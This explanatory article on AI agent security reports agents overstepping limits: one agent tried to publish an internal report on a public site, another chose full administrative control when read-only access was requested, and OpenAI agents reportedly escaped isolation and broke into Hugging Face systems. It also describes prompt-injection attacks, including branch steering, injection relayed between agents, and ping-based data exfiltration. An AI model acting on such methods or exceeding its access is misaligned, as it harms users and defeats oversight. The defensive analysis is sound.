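An attacker can still mislead such an agent within its plan. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's program included a step for closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers call this attack branch steering. Having other models check the screen didn't reliably stop the attack without also blocking harmless pages.

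Restrictions can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for two people to be sent feedback on their websites, and one site contained an instruction to send someone else a malicious link. The first agent did not follow the instruction, but it pasted text from the site into its request to the agent that handled messages. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the malicious message to its program. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their tests worked this way. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but the average success rate on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

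Someone also has to put the boundary in the right place. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites but ran "ping" without asking. Ping looks up a site's address, and the lookup reveals the site's name to whoever runs that site. An attacker running a site could therefore have the agent put a stolen password into the name, then read it from the lookup. The paper also discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

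Rules are harder to write for agents than for phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent might book a flight and then edit a contract, so the right permissions change with each request. A company can let another model write the rules for each task, but then it needs a way to check that they match what the user meant.

### The comparison with social engineering

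OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks on agents increasingly resemble the tricks that work on people. One attack from 2025 looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary office tasks, it told the assistant to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system", and claimed the assistant had full authorisation. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters usually miss attacks like this because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

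OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and any worker will sometimes believe them. Employers train their staff but also use software to limit how much a customer can receive. OpenAI recommends applying the same controls to an agent that a person in its position would face. For example, when ChatGPT is about to pass information from a conversation to an outside site, the system can block the transfer or show the user what ChatGPT would send.

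The Decoder called OpenAI's earlier version of this comparison misleading, but that objection doesn't undermine OpenAI's recommendation. The two problems differ because a model doesn't firmly separate instructions from data, and a trick that works on one copy may work on thousands. Both differences are reasons to restrict an agent at least as tightly as a person in the same job.

### Which protection for which harm?

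Restrictions have to pass a version of Herley's test. A company should restrict its agents when

N × s × H > T × u × v.

On the left, N is the number of attacks that reach the agents in a year, s is the chance that each attack succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. On the right, T is the number of tasks done under the restriction, u is the share of those tasks that fail because of it, and v is the cost of finishing a failed task by hand. The formula assumes that the restriction stops all the attacks.

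The firm in the earlier example could lose $6.8 million a year to 55 successful attacks. Suppose each of the 110 million emails its agents read is one task, and the firm uses a design that makes 13.4% of these tasks fail. If a person needs five minutes at $40 an hour to finish each failed task, the firm spends $49 million to save $6.8 million.

But perhaps only 1% of the tasks involve paying someone or sending files outside the company. The firm can use the strict design for those tasks and remove the payment and external file-sharing tools from the agents doing the other 99%. The failed tasks then cost about $490,000. These workloads are invented, but they show why a firm should restrict dangerous actions rather than everything an agent does.

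Under the formula, restriction is better when H is large, as it usually is when nobody can reverse the action. A person can correct a bad draft before sending it, but can't recall a stolen customer list. Restriction is also better when attackers can keep trying, because a model without a payment tool can't make a payment however many attempts they make. If one email in 1,000 contained an attack instead of one in 10,000, the losses would rise to $68 million, and even using the strict design for every task would pay for itself.

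Software can enforce a restriction only if someone can define the forbidden action. It can check a rule like "never send a file to someone who lacks permission to read it", but not "never give misleading advice". When the harm would come from a model's words or judgement, as with an agent that summarises reports or ranks job applicants, the developer has to rely mainly on model hardening. Restrictions can still help a little. For instance, if a separate copy of the model scores each applicant, one applicant's hidden text can't lower the others' scores.

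Some agents need both system restrictions and a model that can recognise attacks, because restrictions strict enough to be safe on their own would stop them from doing the job. A programming agent has to read unfamiliar code, follow installation guides and run commands. Its owner can block its access to customer data and payment systems and limit which sites it can contact. Within those limits, the agent still relies on the model alone to recognise that a request for a password does not belong in an installation guide.

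### The case for relying more on the model

Models now resist many attacks without added safeguards. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. An average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no added safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. If a model is that hard to fool, a company may lose more from tasks that fail because of a restriction than from attacks. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person could, though it says such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

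The attacker had practised only on an older model, as in Anthropic's own tests. Finding no successes in 72 scenarios is also compatible with about 4% of scenarios being vulnerable. That uncertainty matters far more for an agent that can empty a bank account than for one that drafts replies.

Models can also make distinctions that are hard to write down in advance. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier blocked both actions. A fixed rule could have blocked them only if someone had foreseen each situation. Sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, has the same drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude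 Code auto mode* calls it safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

This is a good reason to have a model check actions that no rule covers, but a poor reason to remove the rules. The classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In a separate exercise by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

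People also turn off restrictions that get in their way, as they did in the quarter of sessions that ran without permission requests. This is a strong argument against asking users for approval all day, but a much weaker one against removing a tool the agent never needed, because the user has nothing to click and may never notice.

Better models strengthen the case for trusting them, but they can also make restrictions less of a hindrance, because a stronger planning model writes programs that can handle more of what the agent finds. In the maintenance tests, CaMeL tended to cause fewer task failures as the models became more capable.
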